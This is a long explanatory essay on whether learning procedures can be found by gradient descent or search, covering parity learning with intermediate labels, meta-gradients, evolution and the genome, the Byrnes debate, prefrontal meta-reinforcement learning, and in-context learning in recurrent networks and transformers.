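Training data can include the intermediate steps of a problem. *Sub-Task Decomposition Enables Learning in Sequence to Sequence Tasks* (Wies, Levine and Shashua, 2022) does this for parity. If there are eight secret positions, the network learns to output the parity of each of four pairs, then of two groups of four, then of all eight, which makes seven steps. During training it receives the correct answers to earlier steps, and afterwards it has to rely on its own. If each step is wrong on 1 per cent of strings, the final answer is wrong on at most 7 per cent.

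They proved that a simple recurrent network, which reads its input one item at a time, learns parity this way in a number of updates that grows only as a power of the string length. They then extended the result to any function a computer can calculate efficiently, given enough intermediate labels. Without those labels, and again under cryptographic assumptions, some of these functions cannot be learned by any efficient algorithm, gradient-based or not.

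Kim and Suzuki proved a more striking version for a one-layer transformer, a small relative of the networks behind current language models. It learns any parity in a single gradient update if it is given intermediate labels. For 64-bit strings with 32 secret positions, there are about 1.8 × 10^18 possible secrets. But the first intermediate step involves only two of the 64 bits, so there are only 2,016 possible pairs. For the right pair, the product of the two bits and the step's label is +1 on every string, while for any other pair it averages about zero. The gradient reflects this difference, which shrinks as 1/d² rather than exponentially as the string length d grows.

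In experiments with 64-bit strings, a model trained only on the final label never learned anything. A second model was also trained on intermediate labels but built each step on its own earlier outputs. It improved at the intermediate steps, but its mistakes accumulated and its accuracy on the final answer stayed at chance. Models solved the problem when they received the correct earlier answers, or when a filter blocked later steps until the earlier ones produced usable output.

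Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues found much the same with images. Each input was a set of small pictures, each of a sloping line, and the label was whether the number of lines sloping one way was odd or even. A network trained on that label alone learned the task with one or two pictures but failed completely with three, even after 20,000 iterations. When the training data also included a label for each picture's slope, 2,500 iterations were enough.

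These results move much of the difficulty from the learner to whoever writes the labels. In the parity problem, the intermediate labels nearly reveal the secret, and Kim and Suzuki's transformer also has a built-in function that turns the average of two bits into their parity. Still, a great deal of human writing contains intermediate steps that people wrote for reasons unrelated to gradient descent. Wies and colleagues cite an experiment on adding eight-digit numbers, in which accuracy rose from about 35 per cent to over 99 per cent when the training text included the intermediate steps. For a general learning procedure, the equivalent would be a record of how somebody learned something, including wrong guesses and corrections. The theorems don't show whether existing records are detailed enough.

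### Taking a gradient through a whole learning run

Engineers can also search for a learning procedure directly. They run an inner learner, measure its final performance, and adjust its settings using the meta-gradient, the gradient of that performance with respect to the settings. This becomes difficult over long runs because small effects multiply.

Suppose the inner learner follows w ← w − ηL′(w) near a local maximum of its loss, where L(w) = −½w². With η = 0.1, each step multiplies w by 1.1, so a small early change in w grows by a factor of about 2.5 × 10^41 after 1,000 steps. If each step instead multiplied w by 0.9, the change would shrink to about 10^−46 of its original size, and the early steps would have almost no effect on the meta-gradient. In a real network the factors are matrices, but they multiply in the same way.

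Two runs with almost identical settings end up with unrelated weights, so the derivative along one run is useless for predicting how the settings perform on average. The weights themselves don't move by 10^41, because the loss curve bends and keeps them within bounds.

Yom (2026), in *Greedy dynamical meta-learning*, gives the example of a point that jumps about between −1 and 1. A setting p controls how readily it crosses to the right half, and q how readily it crosses to the left. Over a long run, its average position is (p − q)/(2p + 2q). When p is 0.2 and q is 0.3, this average is −0.1, and its slope with respect to p is a modest 1.2. But each jump multiplies small differences by at least 1.25, so 1,000 jumps multiply them by more than 10^96. When Yom estimated the slope by multiplying derivatives along the path, the estimate grew towards infinity.

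Evolution strategies avoid the product by using only final results. Running the process with p at 0.3 and then at 0.1 gives average positions of 0 and −0.25. Dividing the difference by 0.2 gives a slope of 1.25, close to the true 1.2. The error comes from measuring across a wide interval. A narrower one would reduce it, but random variation between runs would then obscure the difference. With many settings, the method changes all of them at once by small random amounts, runs the learner with those changes and with their opposites, and moves the settings towards whichever did better. Averaged over many trials, this approximates the gradient.

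Yom estimates that the number of noisy trials needed for a usable gradient grows with the square of the number of settings. A learning rule with 100 settings would need about 10,000 trials, and one with a billion would need 10^18. Yom therefore proposes an outer search over very few settings, with the system itself changing its many weights.

The other common remedy is truncation, in which the engineer follows the derivatives through only a short stretch of the run, typically fewer than 100 steps in recurrent networks according to Yom. This keeps the product manageable but biases the search towards procedures that do well quickly. For example, a learner might estimate a quantity from noisy readings by moving its estimate a fixed fraction of the way towards each new one. If the initial estimate is off by 10 and the readings have a variance of 1, a fraction of 0.5 gives an expected squared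 error of 0.33 after 10 readings, while a fraction of 0.05 gives 36. After 1,000 readings, the error is still 0.33 with a fraction of 0.5 but has fallen to 0.026 with 0.05. A search truncated at 10 readings would therefore choose 0.5, even though its error after 1,000 readings is 13 times as large.

Yom's conclusion that gradient descent is "unfit to produce learning systems" goes too far, because it rests on how such products usually behave, not on a proof about every learner. The factor depends on the procedure. The slot-machine game needs only running totals, which add each result to what was there before, so the factor is exactly 1 however long the game. Short runs are also safe, since even a factor of 1.1 per step grows to only 2.6 over ten pulls. A transformer handles all the examples in its prompt in parallel, so the gradient passes through its layers and not through one step per example.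 The problem is serious for complicated procedures that run for a long time, such as those of a system meant to keep learning for months.

### From parity to ordinary tasks

Parity on random strings is very unlike ordinary tasks. A network that has learned only to detect fur will already recognise some cats, and a language model that has learned only which words are common will predict the next word better than chance. When partial knowledge improves performance in this way, gradient descent has a signal to follow, and the theorems predict neither failure nor success. *From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026), a survey of deep learning theory, finds that no single classical framework can account for how well these networks perform, so we shouldn't expect theory to sort natural tasks into learnable and unlearnable ones.

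A general learner also shouldn't have to succeed at everything. If the usual cryptographic assumptions hold, no efficient method, including gradient descent and the brain, can learn every function that a computer can calculate efficiently. Failing at a task that no learner can do is therefore not evidence that a learner lacks generality. Gradient descent's failure on noiseless parity is more troubling because another learner solves it with a few dozen examples.

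A person faced with 30-bit parity strings would probably do no better than the networks at first. They might eventually think of comparing examples in pairs, which would make the problem easy. More practice with their original approach would never have been enough, because they needed to use the data differently. Gradient descent on the parity labels, with approximate gradients averaged over large batches, cannot make a similar change. But a network trained by gradient descent on other data, such as mathematics textbooks, might be able to recognise a set of equations in its prompt and solve them by elimination.

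## Do evolution and the brain show that a general learner has to be found by search?

The human brain can sometimes find a better way to use its data, and it evolved by natural selection, without a designer. Natural selection is a cruder search than gradient descent because it has no gradient to follow. Genomes vary at random, and the variants whose carriers leave more offspring become more common. Over hundreds of millions of years, this produced animals that learn within a lifetime, including humans, who can learn almost any subject.

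If evolution, a crude outer learner, found a general learner once, gradient descent might also find one, or every general learner might have to come from this kind of search.

### What fits in a genome

The size of the genome is one reason to think that evolution produced a learner and not just a large stock of ready-made skills. The human genome has about 3 billion nucleotides, the letters of DNA. Each comes in four kinds and so holds 2 bits, which makes 6 billion bits, or less than 1 gigabyte. Zador (2019), in *A critique of pure learning and what artificial neural networks can learn*, compares this with the brain's wiring. The brain has about 100 billion neurons, each with at least 1,000 synapses (connections to other neurons). Picking one target out of 100 billion takes about 37 bits, so a full list of connections would need 3.7 × 10^15 bits, about 600,000 times the genome's total capacity.

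By the same calculation, the genome of the small worm *C. elegans* has room to list every connection in its nervous system. The worm has 302 neurons and about 7,000 synapses, so the list would take roughly 7 kilobytes. Worms of the same inbred strain do have largely the same wiring. For a large brain, the genome can hold only rules for wiring, a limit that Zador calls the genomic bottleneck.

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, drew a stronger conclusion from similar figures. In *Against evolution as an analogy for how humans will create AGI* (2021), he compared a genome of under 1 gigabyte with more than 100 trillion synapses in the neocortex, and inferred that people learn almost all their knowledge within a lifetime. After a reader objected, he added a correction saying that the number of synapses doesn't measure how much information is stored, since 100 trillion synapses in a perfectly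 regular grid would store none. He thought his conclusion would hold even under extremely conservative assumptions, but he didn't work through them.

The correction matters because learning is only one of the things that can account for the gap between a small genome and a large brain. A short rule repeated billions of times also produces many synapses, as does chance during development. Zador relies on the same gap but argues that most animal behaviour is innate. A colt can walk within hours of birth, and deer mice raised by foster mothers of another species still dig burrows like those of their biological parents.

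A small genome can apparently also encode a good deal of skill. In *Encoding innate ability through a genomic bottleneck*, Shuvaev, Lachi and colleagues (2024) built an artificial version of the bottleneck, which compresses a network's wiring and then unpacks it. According to Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, where they did the work, the unpacked network recognises images almost as well as state-of-the-art systems without further training.

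Byrnes and Zador disagree less than they seem to. Byrnes uses "knowledge" to mean connected concepts, and he accepts that animals start life with impressive instincts. Zador calls humans an outlier that may spend more time learning than any other animal. He says a species that performs at 98 per cent of its adult level from birth will outcompete one that starts at 50 per cent and needs a month to catch up. Learning is worth the slower start when the genome can't specify in advance what the animal will need to know, such as where fruit grows in its valley. The coin toss before each slot-machine game favours learning for the same reason.

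### Byrnes's case for writing the learner by hand

Byrnes doesn't dispute how the brain arose. He disputes that artificial general intelligence (AGI) will arise in a similar way, which he takes to involve three claims:

1. People write an outer algorithm, which then searches automatically for an inner one.
2. The outer algorithm does most of the design work, so that people look at the result and have no idea how it learns.
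3. The inner algorithm is the AGI on its own, and the outer one doesn't need to run while the system works on a question. A person with a hard question doesn't have to wait for a few generations of descendants to answer it.

He expects AGI to fit only two of these three. He prefers the comparison "genome = code", in which the genome corresponds to the program that engineers write, a person's lifetime of learning to the training run, and the adult to the trained model. Engineers take the place of evolution. On this view, gradient descent resembles a child's learning rather than natural selection, and a human-written learning rule could be enough.

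Byrnes then asks how a system could come to build an ever-growing web of knowledge, and finds five cases:

1. The outer algorithm keeps running while the system is in use, and the two algorithms build knowledge together.
2. The inner algorithm learns everything from scratch. The outer algorithm then edits it and starts it again from nothing, as evolution did with brains.
3. The inner algorithm can learn from scratch, but each edited version usually inherits the knowledge of the one before.
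4. People write the initial knowledge, and the inner algorithm extends it.
5. The outer algorithm builds both the initial knowledge and an ability to extend it without limit.

Byrnes thinks AGI will probably keep learning during use, as people do. A person who couldn't form memories during a conversation would soon lose track of it.

Byrnes rules out repeated restarts because they would take too long. A child needs years to acquire common sense, and he guesses that an early AGI would need at least weeks or months for each run. The search would then get only dozens of bits of feedback, which is enough to tune a few settings in a human design. Picking the best of a million copies run in parallel would supply only 20 bits per round, or 2,400 bits over ten years of month-long rounds. A meta-gradient would give far more information per run, but meta-gradients tend to explode or vanish over runs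 as long as a month.

If new versions of a system inherit knowledge from earlier ones, or people supply the initial knowledge, then people must also design the format that stores it. Byrnes counts both cases as human design, because the format determines much of how the system learns.

That leaves an outer algorithm that builds a knowledgeable learner, which is the closest of the five to a language model. Byrnes calls his argument here the weakest link in this part of the post. He sees two difficulties, the first of which is how to reward the system for learning. A system that reads a biology textbook and then takes a quiz will do better if it already knew biology, so training may just add knowledge to the weights. Evolution avoided this because the genome was too small to hold a textbook's worth of knowledge. An engineer could also avoid it by giving the system a textbook about a different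 invented world each time.

The other difficulty is that someone would have to solve the core problem twice. Gradient descent would need to build an open-ended understanding of the world in the weights, and the resulting network would need to build one in its activations by a different method. Byrnes expects that engineers who had the first method working would keep running it and not bother with the second.

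He also thinks automated search works best for programs that take little computation to run and are "horrifically complicated". An image classifier is both, since it runs thousands of times a second and has to capture details such as the shape and colour of trucks. A learning algorithm may run for weeks on a supercomputer, but its principles are simple, and people wrote all the well-known ones. Similarly, engineers who wanted to build flying machines studied wings and air instead of breeding generations of random machines.

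Byrnes's last reason is speed. Neural networks mostly multiply matrices, so if the inner learner needs to sort a list or store something in memory, the search must build that operation out of matrix multiplications, even though the chip can do it much faster in other ways. A team that understood the same algorithm could write it as ordinary code, which he thinks might run orders of magnitude faster.

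### The replies

One commenter accused Byrnes of ignoring Jeff Clune, a machine-learning researcher who wants algorithms to generate both AI systems and the tasks that train them. The commenter also cited the "bitter lesson", an essay in which the computer scientist Richard Sutton argues that general methods which exploit more computation eventually beat hand-built knowledge. By that reasoning, hand-written learning rules might lose to search, just as hand-written chess knowledge lost to learning. Byrnes replied that Sutton was warning against writing in facts, such as the value of a queen, and that every success Sutton describes is a human-written learning algorithm. This is a fair reading of the examples, but it doesn't show that human-written learning algorithms won't eventually lose to ones found by search.

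The commenter also pointed to a 2021 evolutionary search that found temporal-difference learning, a standard method for predicting rewards. Byrnes calculated that the search had supplied at most 104 bits of information. The rest of the learner was probably thousands of lines of human code, and the researchers had deliberately made the search space broad enough to include existing methods. This supports his claim that people did most of the design, but it doesn't settle whether a search can find better rules than people do.

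Another commenter noted that GPT-3 can read a 1,000-word article and answer questions about it, which makes it a learning algorithm of a sort, and gradient descent found it. The commenter estimated that a learned implementation would be slower by well under tenfold, because engineers can choose a network that suits their hardware. Byrnes thought that a plain recurrent network imitating tree search would be slowed far more, but neither had measured it. The commenter conceded that meta-learning had progressed slowly, which might raise the computation needed for a fully automatic route from 10^28 operations to 10^33, a large increase but not an impossible one.

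Byrnes didn't think GPT-3's kind of learning would go far enough. He argued that people can understand a banana hat at first sight by combining two ideas they already have, but can't learn linear algebra without changing their synapses, because too many of the new concepts depend on one another. Rohin Shah replied that an AI system could write what it learned to an external memory, and that engineers could retrain it every few days. Byrnes answered that notes are not enough, because a bicycle mechanic has thousands of connected facts that come to mind when they are relevant, while notes become harder to use as they pile up.

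So the two disagreed mainly about whether a system can keep learning without changing its weights, and evolution provides little evidence about that. Byrnes returned to the question in a 2026 argument about continual learning. A commenter on his draft suggested a way around the argument, which is to have the inner algorithm change the weights itself, using a rule shaped by training. Such a system would resemble an evolved brain much more closely.

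### What evolution throws away

Evolution can keep far less of what is learned than gradient descent can. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, points out that when a generation of animals dies, everything its members learned is lost, and only a slight change in the balance of genes remains. At a conservative two updates per second for 20 years, one human brain makes about 1.2 billion updates per generation, while evolution makes one. If culture passes on even a ten-thousandth of what people learn, it advances about 100,000 times faster than biological evolution.

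Pope argues against the prediction that AI systems will suddenly gain abilities much faster than training can add them, as humans did relative to evolution. He thinks humans made this jump because they became able to pass on what they learned, not because evolution suddenly produced a far better inner learner. AI training has no comparable loss of learning to eliminate, because each gradient step changes the same weights that hold the system's knowledge, and the next step continues from there.

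This weakens the precedent in another way. Evolution could store very little of what an animal needed to know, so a capacity to learn was among the most useful things it could store, whereas gradient descent can store the knowledge itself. Zador even suggests that a tight limit on storage helps, because it favours general wiring rules over specific ones. For example, the visual and auditory parts of the cortex have quite similar wiring. A network with billions of adjustable weights is under much less pressure to find general rules.

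But stored knowledge can't include facts that don't exist yet, such as next week's prices or the rules of a game invented tomorrow. Pope's argument is also mainly about how engineers allocate computation. He considers it absurd to give an inner learning process billions of times more computation than the outer one, and for MAML he cites a follow-up study in which removing almost the whole inner loop caused little loss of performance. Neither point rules out an inner learner that forms as a by-product of ordinary training.

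### A second learner in the prefrontal cortex

Evolution may not be the only outer learner behind human intelligence. Some brain cells release dopamine when a reward is better than expected. In the standard account, this signal adjusts synapses so that the animal repeats what worked. Neurons in the prefrontal cortex, at the front of the brain, also track recent choices and rewards and seem to compute the value of each option themselves. The brain would then have two systems for learning from reward, one that changes synapses and one that works through neural activity.

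In *Prefrontal cortex as a meta-reinforcement learning system* (2018), Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues propose that the dopamine system trains the prefrontal cortex. They assume that the prefrontal cortex and the deeper structures connected to it form a recurrent network, in which activity feeds back and so carries information forward in time. They also assume that dopamine adjusts the network's synapses by a simple rule, and that the animal faces a series of related tasks. Under these conditions, slow changes to the synapses should produce a faster learning procedure that runs in the network's activity.

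To test the idea, they trained artificial recurrent networks by reinforcement learning, froze the weights, and compared the results with six sets of findings from animals and people. One was Harry Harlow's 1949 experiment. A monkey chose between two unfamiliar objects, one of which always hid food, and after six tries Harlow replaced both. After long practice, the monkeys needed only one try with each new pair to know which object to choose. The frozen networks did the same with pictures. However, the published curves average only the 14 of 50 networks that reached the highest performance, so training often fell short.

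In another experiment, people gave more weight to each new result when the payoffs were changing often. The frozen network did the same, and about 37 per cent of its units tracked how changeable the payoffs were. Its learning rate within the task was orders of magnitude higher than the 0.00005 used to train it, so it was not running a copy of the procedure that trained it.

The theory also accounts for some puzzling dopamine signals. Monkeys looked at one of two targets, only one of which gave juice, and the experimenters occasionally switched which one did. Once a monkey discovered that one target had changed, its dopamine cells responded differently to the other, even before it had tried that one again. The network's prediction errors showed the same pattern, although the monkeys' response was weaker for the target they hadn't yet retried.

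In a two-step task, each action usually led to one place and occasionally to another. If an action leads to the unusual place and a reward follows, a learner that only links actions to rewards will repeat the action, but one that uses the odds of reaching each place will switch. Rats and people typically switch, and so did the network, although its training rule used no model of the odds. The network's prediction errors closely matched those of a planning algorithm (r² = 0.89) and were almost unrelated to those of the simpler learner.

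The network also divided its choices between two options much as monkeys do, and it reproduced the results of an experiment in which blocking or stimulating dopamine shifted animals' preferences between levers. Its weights stayed fixed throughout, so the dopamine signal in the model worked as information and not as a trigger for synaptic change.

All this shows that the proposed mechanism could produce the data, but the idea that the brain uses it is a conjecture. Wang and colleagues looked for qualitative matches rather than close fits to the measurements, and mostly treated the prefrontal cortex as one uniform network. They made testable predictions, for example that disrupting dopamine early in training would interfere with the planning-like behaviour in the two-step task.

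In the most direct later test, Hattori, Hedrick and colleagues (2023) trained mice to choose between two water spouts whose payoffs changed every 60 to 80 trials (*Meta-reinforcement learning via orbitofrontal cortex*). In five mice, a light-activated protein blocked synapses from strengthening in the orbitofrontal cortex, a prefrontal region, for three seconds after every choice. Over 30 sessions, these mice learned to use recent rewards more slowly than five control mice. In mice that were already experts, the same block did not impair learning from trial to trial.

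The theory predicts this result if synaptic changes build a fast learner that then runs on activity. But the block only delayed the slow learning, and it affected one form of plasticity in one region, so synapses elsewhere may have contributed. Artificial networks trained on the same task learned that a neglected spout becomes more likely to hold water, but the mice apparently did not.

Sun, Comrie and colleagues (2026), in *Meta-learning is expressed through altered prefrontal cortical dynamics*, recorded prefrontal activity in four rats as they learned a new rule in a maze. Under this rule, the chance of reward was 80 per cent lower when a rat returned to a port in the same patch, and visiting another patch restored it. Early on, activity moved in opposite directions after reward and after no reward. Later, it moved in the direction associated with leaving the patch in both cases, which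 suits the new rule. The recordings show that the brain's way of updating values changed with experience, but not what caused the change. Neither experiment establishes that dopamine does the training.

### What one precedent can prove

Evolution shows that a crude search can produce a general learner, but not that search is necessary, because there were no engineers who could have designed one instead. Flight also first arose through natural selection, and people later designed aircraft by hand.

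Even if evolution shows that search can produce a general learner, we can infer little from it about how likely a search is to succeed or how much searching it takes. Zador writes that the search involved countless quadrillions of animals. If it had failed on Earth, nobody would be here to discuss it, so its success doesn't show how often such searches succeed. Evolution is also weak evidence about gradient descent, because gradient descent can store knowledge that evolution had to leave each animal to learn.

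The prefrontal theory is a closer parallel. If it is right, a simple rule for changing connections can build a faster learner inside the same network, without a separate search over learning algorithms during the animal's life. But the evidence so far comes from choices between a few levers, spouts and pictures, which are much simpler tasks than learning French. Brains also never stop changing their synapses, so we can't tell from them how much a learner could learn through its activity alone.

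## Do networks trained by gradient descent develop learning procedures of their own?

Engineers can stop every change to the connections in an artificial network, unlike in a brain, and check whether it still learns. Researchers already knew in the 1990s that a recurrent network with fixed weights can carry out a learning procedure. *Learning To Learn Using Gradient Descent* (Hochreiter, Younger and Conwell, 2001) cites earlier work that had proved it. The difficulty was finding the right weights. Earlier attempts had used genetic algorithms, which imitate evolution, but they needed far too much computation for networks with many weights. Hochreiter and his co-authors instead used gradient descent as the outer learner.

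### Learning a function from examples

Their network handles one example at a time, and all the examples in a sequence come from the same function. At step j the network receives an input x_j together with the correct answer for the previous input, y_(j−1), and has to predict y_j. It doesn't receive y_j until the next step, because otherwise it could copy the answer to its output. The error counts at every step, so gradient descent favours weights that let the network work out each new function quickly.

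The easiest functions took two bits and returned one bit. Two older kinds of recurrent network failed to learn how to learn these functions, one of them after 40,000 passes through the training data. A long short-term memory (LSTM) network succeeded within 1,000 passes. LSTM is a design whose memory cells can hold a value unchanged for many steps.

Hochreiter and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect an LSTM network to develop a learning procedure. All the examples are equally informative about the function, so an early one should affect the final prediction as much as a recent one. This requires each step to multiply small differences by about 1 on average, which avoids the exploding and vanishing products that make meta-gradients difficult. LSTM cells come close to meeting this requirement. Gradient descent therefore found the learning procedure, but only in a network that people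 had designed to retain information.

After training, the network needed about 6 examples to learn a new function of two bits. The hardest functions were quadratics in two variables, with six random coefficients. A network with 5,373 weights trained on 128 of them for 25,000 passes and could then learn a new one from 35 examples. Hochreiter and colleagues knew of no step-by-step learning method that did comparably well. But the examples contained no noise, so six well-chosen ones would have been enough to calculate the coefficients exactly, while the network's predictions on new functions were typically off by about 0.026, on outputs between 0.2 and 0.8.

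The length of the training sequences affected which learning procedure emerged. For another family of functions, training with 64 examples per function produced a procedure that learned in about 10 examples. With 1,000 examples per function, errors on the first few examples mattered less, and the resulting procedure needed about 50 examples but was more accurate.

### Learning from rewards

Hochreiter's network always found out the right answer one step later. In reinforcement learning, a system finds out only how much reward its own action brought, so it also has to decide what to try. Two groups extended the method to this case in 2016, in *Learning to reinforcement learn* (Wang, Kurth-Nelson and colleagues, 2016) and *RL²* (Duan, Schulman and colleagues, 2016). At each step their networks compute

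(h_t, π_t) = f_w(h_(t−1), a_(t−1), r_(t−1), x_t)

Here a_(t−1) is the last action, r_(t−1) is the reward that followed, and x_t is the network's current observation. The hidden state h holds the activations that the network carries from one step to the next, and π_t gives the probability of each possible next action. The weights w are the same at every step.

In a slot-machine game, h starts at a fixed value and the first pull is a guess. If the network pulls left and wins, its next input includes "left" and "1", which change h. The result of each later pull changes h again. When the game ends, the program resets h and draws a new machine with different payouts.

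Duan and colleagues also used tasks that take several attempts, such as finding a target in a maze. The network keeps its hidden state from one attempt to the next and loses it only when the maze changes. Training maximises the total reward over all attempts at the same maze, so learning the layout early increases that total. *Meta-Learning and Meta-Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the need to explore as implicit in this objective, since nobody has to add a separate reward for exploring.

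An ordinary reinforcement-learning algorithm adjusts the weights w during training. To test the trained network, Wang and colleagues set the learning rate to zero, which kept w fixed, and gave the network 300 new games of 100 pulls each. Suppose the network pulls left and wins on both pull 2 and pull 50. Its weights and latest result are the same both times, so if its next choices differ, the difference must come from the hidden state h or from a counter that gives the pull number. The counter contains no information about the arms, so any improvement during a game that depends on which arm pays better must come through h.

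Two comparisons support the idea that trained networks develop their own learning procedures. When Wang and colleagues removed the reward from the input, performance fell to chance on every slot-machine task. They also discuss a maze in which the goal moved between episodes. An LSTM network took about 100 steps to find the goal the first time and about 30 on later visits, while a network without memory didn't get any faster.

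The frozen networks did well against methods people had written for slot machines. With 10 arms and 100 pulls, Duan and colleagues' network collected 83.5 rewards on average, compared with 49.9 for random pulls and 82.8 for the Gittins index. The Gittins index is the best possible method when the game never ends and later rewards count for less, so another method can do slightly better over 100 pulls. With 50 arms and 500 pulls, however, the network collected 438.9 and the Gittins index 463.7.

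To find out why, Duan and colleagues trained the same kind of network to copy the choices of the Gittins method, and it then did as well as that method. The network was therefore capable of a better procedure, but reinforcement learning hadn't reached the weights for it, which makes this a measured case of the reachability problem.

In small mazes, a successful first attempt took 52 steps on average and a successful second attempt took 39, so the network was using information from the first. Occasionally it failed to retain the target's location and searched again. Further attempts brought no more improvement. These figures come from the best training run because results varied greatly with the starting weights.

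The clearest case of a network choosing to gather information comes from a game in the paper by Wang and colleagues, in which the player has 11 arms and five pulls. One of the first ten arms pays 5 and the other nine pay 1. The eleventh pays at most 1, but the amount shows which arm is the good one (0.2 means arm 2). Pulling one of the first ten at random earns 1.4 on average, while pulling the eleventh earns 0.55. But a player who starts with the eleventh arm can collect 5 on each of the remaining four pulls, for an average total of 20.55. Trying the first ten one at a time until the good one is found gives an average total of 11. The trained network pulled the eleventh arm once and then switched directly to the good one.

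### Whether this had to happen

Matthew Botvinick, who directed neuroscience research at DeepMind and co-authored the paper, later said his group had stumbled on the result. In his account, a second learning algorithm appears whenever a system with memory has its weights trained by reinforcement learning on a series of related tasks. A 2020 forum post about his account presented the effect as practically unavoidable, and some readers took it as evidence that mesa-optimizers, networks that search internally for good options, would be common and hard to prevent.

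Rohin Shah objected that this was extremely basic theory. In a game where the player can't see which arm is better, the best action depends on what has happened so far, so any good policy must use its history, and training rewards good policies. He thought the outcome could just as reasonably be called a separate learning algorithm as a policy that responds to its observations. He agreed that the learning took place in the activations, but complained that readers were treating a predictable result as important evidence.

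The post's writer replied that most of the researchers had published on machine learning before, so ignorance of basic theory was unlikely to explain their surprise. The writer added that Duan and colleagues described a very similar result in similar terms. But Duan and colleagues weren't surprised, because they had built their network so that it could learn in its activations. That rather supports Shah, and so does the 2001 paper, which Wang and colleagues cite as the basis of their method.

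The theory describes what the best policy does, though, not whether gradient descent will find it. Experiments suggest that "unavoidable" is too strong. In Wang and colleagues' version of Harlow's task, where a network has to learn which of two unfamiliar pictures brings a reward, 43 per cent of training runs with the better network design reached the highest performance, compared with 26 per cent with a simpler design. All of these runs met Botvinick's three conditions, so those conditions don't guarantee an inner learner, though one may well appear when they hold. Wang and colleagues had also listed the last action and reward among the necessary inputs, and without the reward their networks learned nothing useful during a game.

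The experiments also don't show whether hard and varied tasks are enough to produce an inner learner (4a) or whether people have to design the training to reward learning (4b). Both views predict success here, because people assembled families of related tasks and scored the network on how well it did on each new one.

The result is much weaker evidence of internal search. One commenter who agreed with Shah pointed out that it revealed nothing about the networks' internal structure. Another noted that a very simple rule could pass the picture test, such as choosing the picture with the best recent rewards nine times out of ten and a random picture otherwise. A third replied that the networks seemed to do more than repeat the last winning choice, and to track the statistics an ideal player would need. Researchers can check this by examining what the networks' hidden state contains.

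### What the hidden state keeps track of

Coin tossing is a convenient test because the ideal method is known. Suppose a program draws a coin whose chance of landing heads could be anything from 0 to 1, with every value equally likely, and tosses it repeatedly. After n_H heads and n_T tails, the best estimate of the chance that the next toss is heads is

(n_H + 1)/(n_H + n_T + 2)

This gives one half before the first toss and three fifths after two heads and a tail. The order of the tosses makes no difference, so a predictor only has to keep running totals of heads and tails. Ten tosses can produce 1,024 sequences but only 11 pairs of totals.

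*Meta-learning of Sequential Strategies* (Ortega, Wang and colleagues, 2019) explains why training on many coins should lead to such a predictor. A case with two coins shows the reasoning. One lands heads 80 per cent of the time and the other 20 per cent, and each sequence comes from one of them, chosen with equal probability. Out of 1,000 sequences, about 500 begin with heads, 400 from the first coin and 100 from the second. The next toss is also heads in 320 of the 400 and 20 of the 100, a total of 340 out of 500, or 68 per cent.

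The usual loss for predictions of this kind is −log p, where p is the probability that the network gave to what happened. Among sequences that begin with heads, the average loss is lowest if the network gives heads a probability of 68 per cent on the next toss. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, produces the same figure. After one head, the chance that the first coin is in use is 80 per cent, and 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.68. In the training data, about 68 per cent of the sequences that begin with heads have heads next, so the network only has to match that frequency and doesn't need to apply Bayes' rule or represent either coin.

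Ortega and colleagues trained an LSTM network with 20 memory cells on 100,000 sequences of ten coin tosses, using a new coin for each sequence. They plotted the network's memory states along the two directions in which the states varied most. Although nobody had programmed the network to count, the states formed a grid very similar to that of an ideal predictor, in which a head moves the state one way and a tail another.

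This is the best evidence so far of what an inner learner computes, but it is a resemblance between two diagrams for a very simple task. Training doesn't force a network to use the smallest possible set of states, and Ortega and colleagues found that networks with different starting weights can end up with different sets. *Meta-Learned Models of Cognition* (2023) adds that the theoretical match with the ideal predictor requires that the network can represent the ideal strategy and that training reaches the best possible weights. Duan's network with 50 arms met the first condition, as the copying experiment showed, but not the second.

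Matching the ideal is harder when the network has to act. A network's predictions don't affect coin tosses, so its training data are right from the start. But a network that plays slot machines produces its own data, and at first it plays badly. Training has to improve its choices and its use of past results at the same time, without examples of ideal play to copy.

A network that keeps two totals and calculates a ratio is an inner learner but not a mesa-optimizer, as is a planet network that uses a formula. A slot-machine player also needs a rule for choosing an arm, and finding the ideal rule takes a lot of calculation, which training would have to do in advance.

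### From recurrent networks to transformers

More recent work calls this ability in-context reinforcement learning, and many of its networks are transformers, which can use a record of past actions and rewards directly, without compressing it into one hidden state. In *Convergence and Emergence of In-Context Reinforcement Learning with Chain of Thought* (2026), Xie, Chandra and colleagues distinguish two ways of training such networks. In the supervised approach, engineers record a known learning algorithm as it improves at a task and train the network to imitate it, so the network would be expected to behave like the algorithm. In the other approach, which Duan's and Wang's groups used, the network is trained only to act well or to predict rewards accurately, with no learning algorithm to imitate. Xie and colleagues also cite a 2026 report by Song and co-authors that large language models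 can improve over repeated attempts at a task if their prompt includes a numerical score for each attempt.

Theory for the second way of training is recent and covers simple cases. Xie and colleagues study policy evaluation, in which a system follows fixed behaviour and has to estimate how much reward will follow from each situation. The standard human-written method is temporal-difference learning, which dates from 1988. Let v(s) be the estimated value of situation s, calculated by multiplying each of its features x by a number in a list w and adding up the results. After a move from s to s′ that brings reward R, the update is

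w ← w + α(R + γv(s′) − v(s))x

where α is the step size and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose s has a single feature equal to 1 and a current value of 5, the reward is 1, the next situation has a value of 6, and γ is 0.9. The new evidence puts the value at 1 + 0.9 × 6 = 6.4. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate moves a tenth of the way there, to 5.14.

In this setting, w is part of the text that the transformer writes, and the transformer's own weights are frozen. The prompt contains a record of situations and rewards, followed by a first guess of w = 0. The transformer then writes new values of w one after another, much as a language model writes out its reasoning. Xie and colleagues prove that, with suitable weights, a single layer of a simplified transformer produces exactly the same values as temporal-difference learning in which each update is averaged over the whole record.

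They also prove that each new w reduces the remaining error by at least a fixed proportion, up to a constant, until the error reaches a floor that depends on the length of the record. If the proportion were a tenth, about half a per cent of the initial error would remain after 50 steps. More steps can't reduce the error below the floor, because the record contains limited information. A record four times as long would roughly halve the sampling errors that cause the floor.

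Xie and colleagues show that these weights are a global minimum of a training loss based on temporal-difference learning, which means that no other weights achieve a lower loss. This extends 2025 proofs by a different Wang and co-authors for transformers that do one update per layer. Gradient descent won't necessarily find a global minimum, however. A network that computes parity is also a global minimum of its training loss, but gradient descent practically never finds one for long strings. Xie and colleagues did see the predicted weights emerge in small controlled experiments, so in this case there is some evidence from both proof and experiment.

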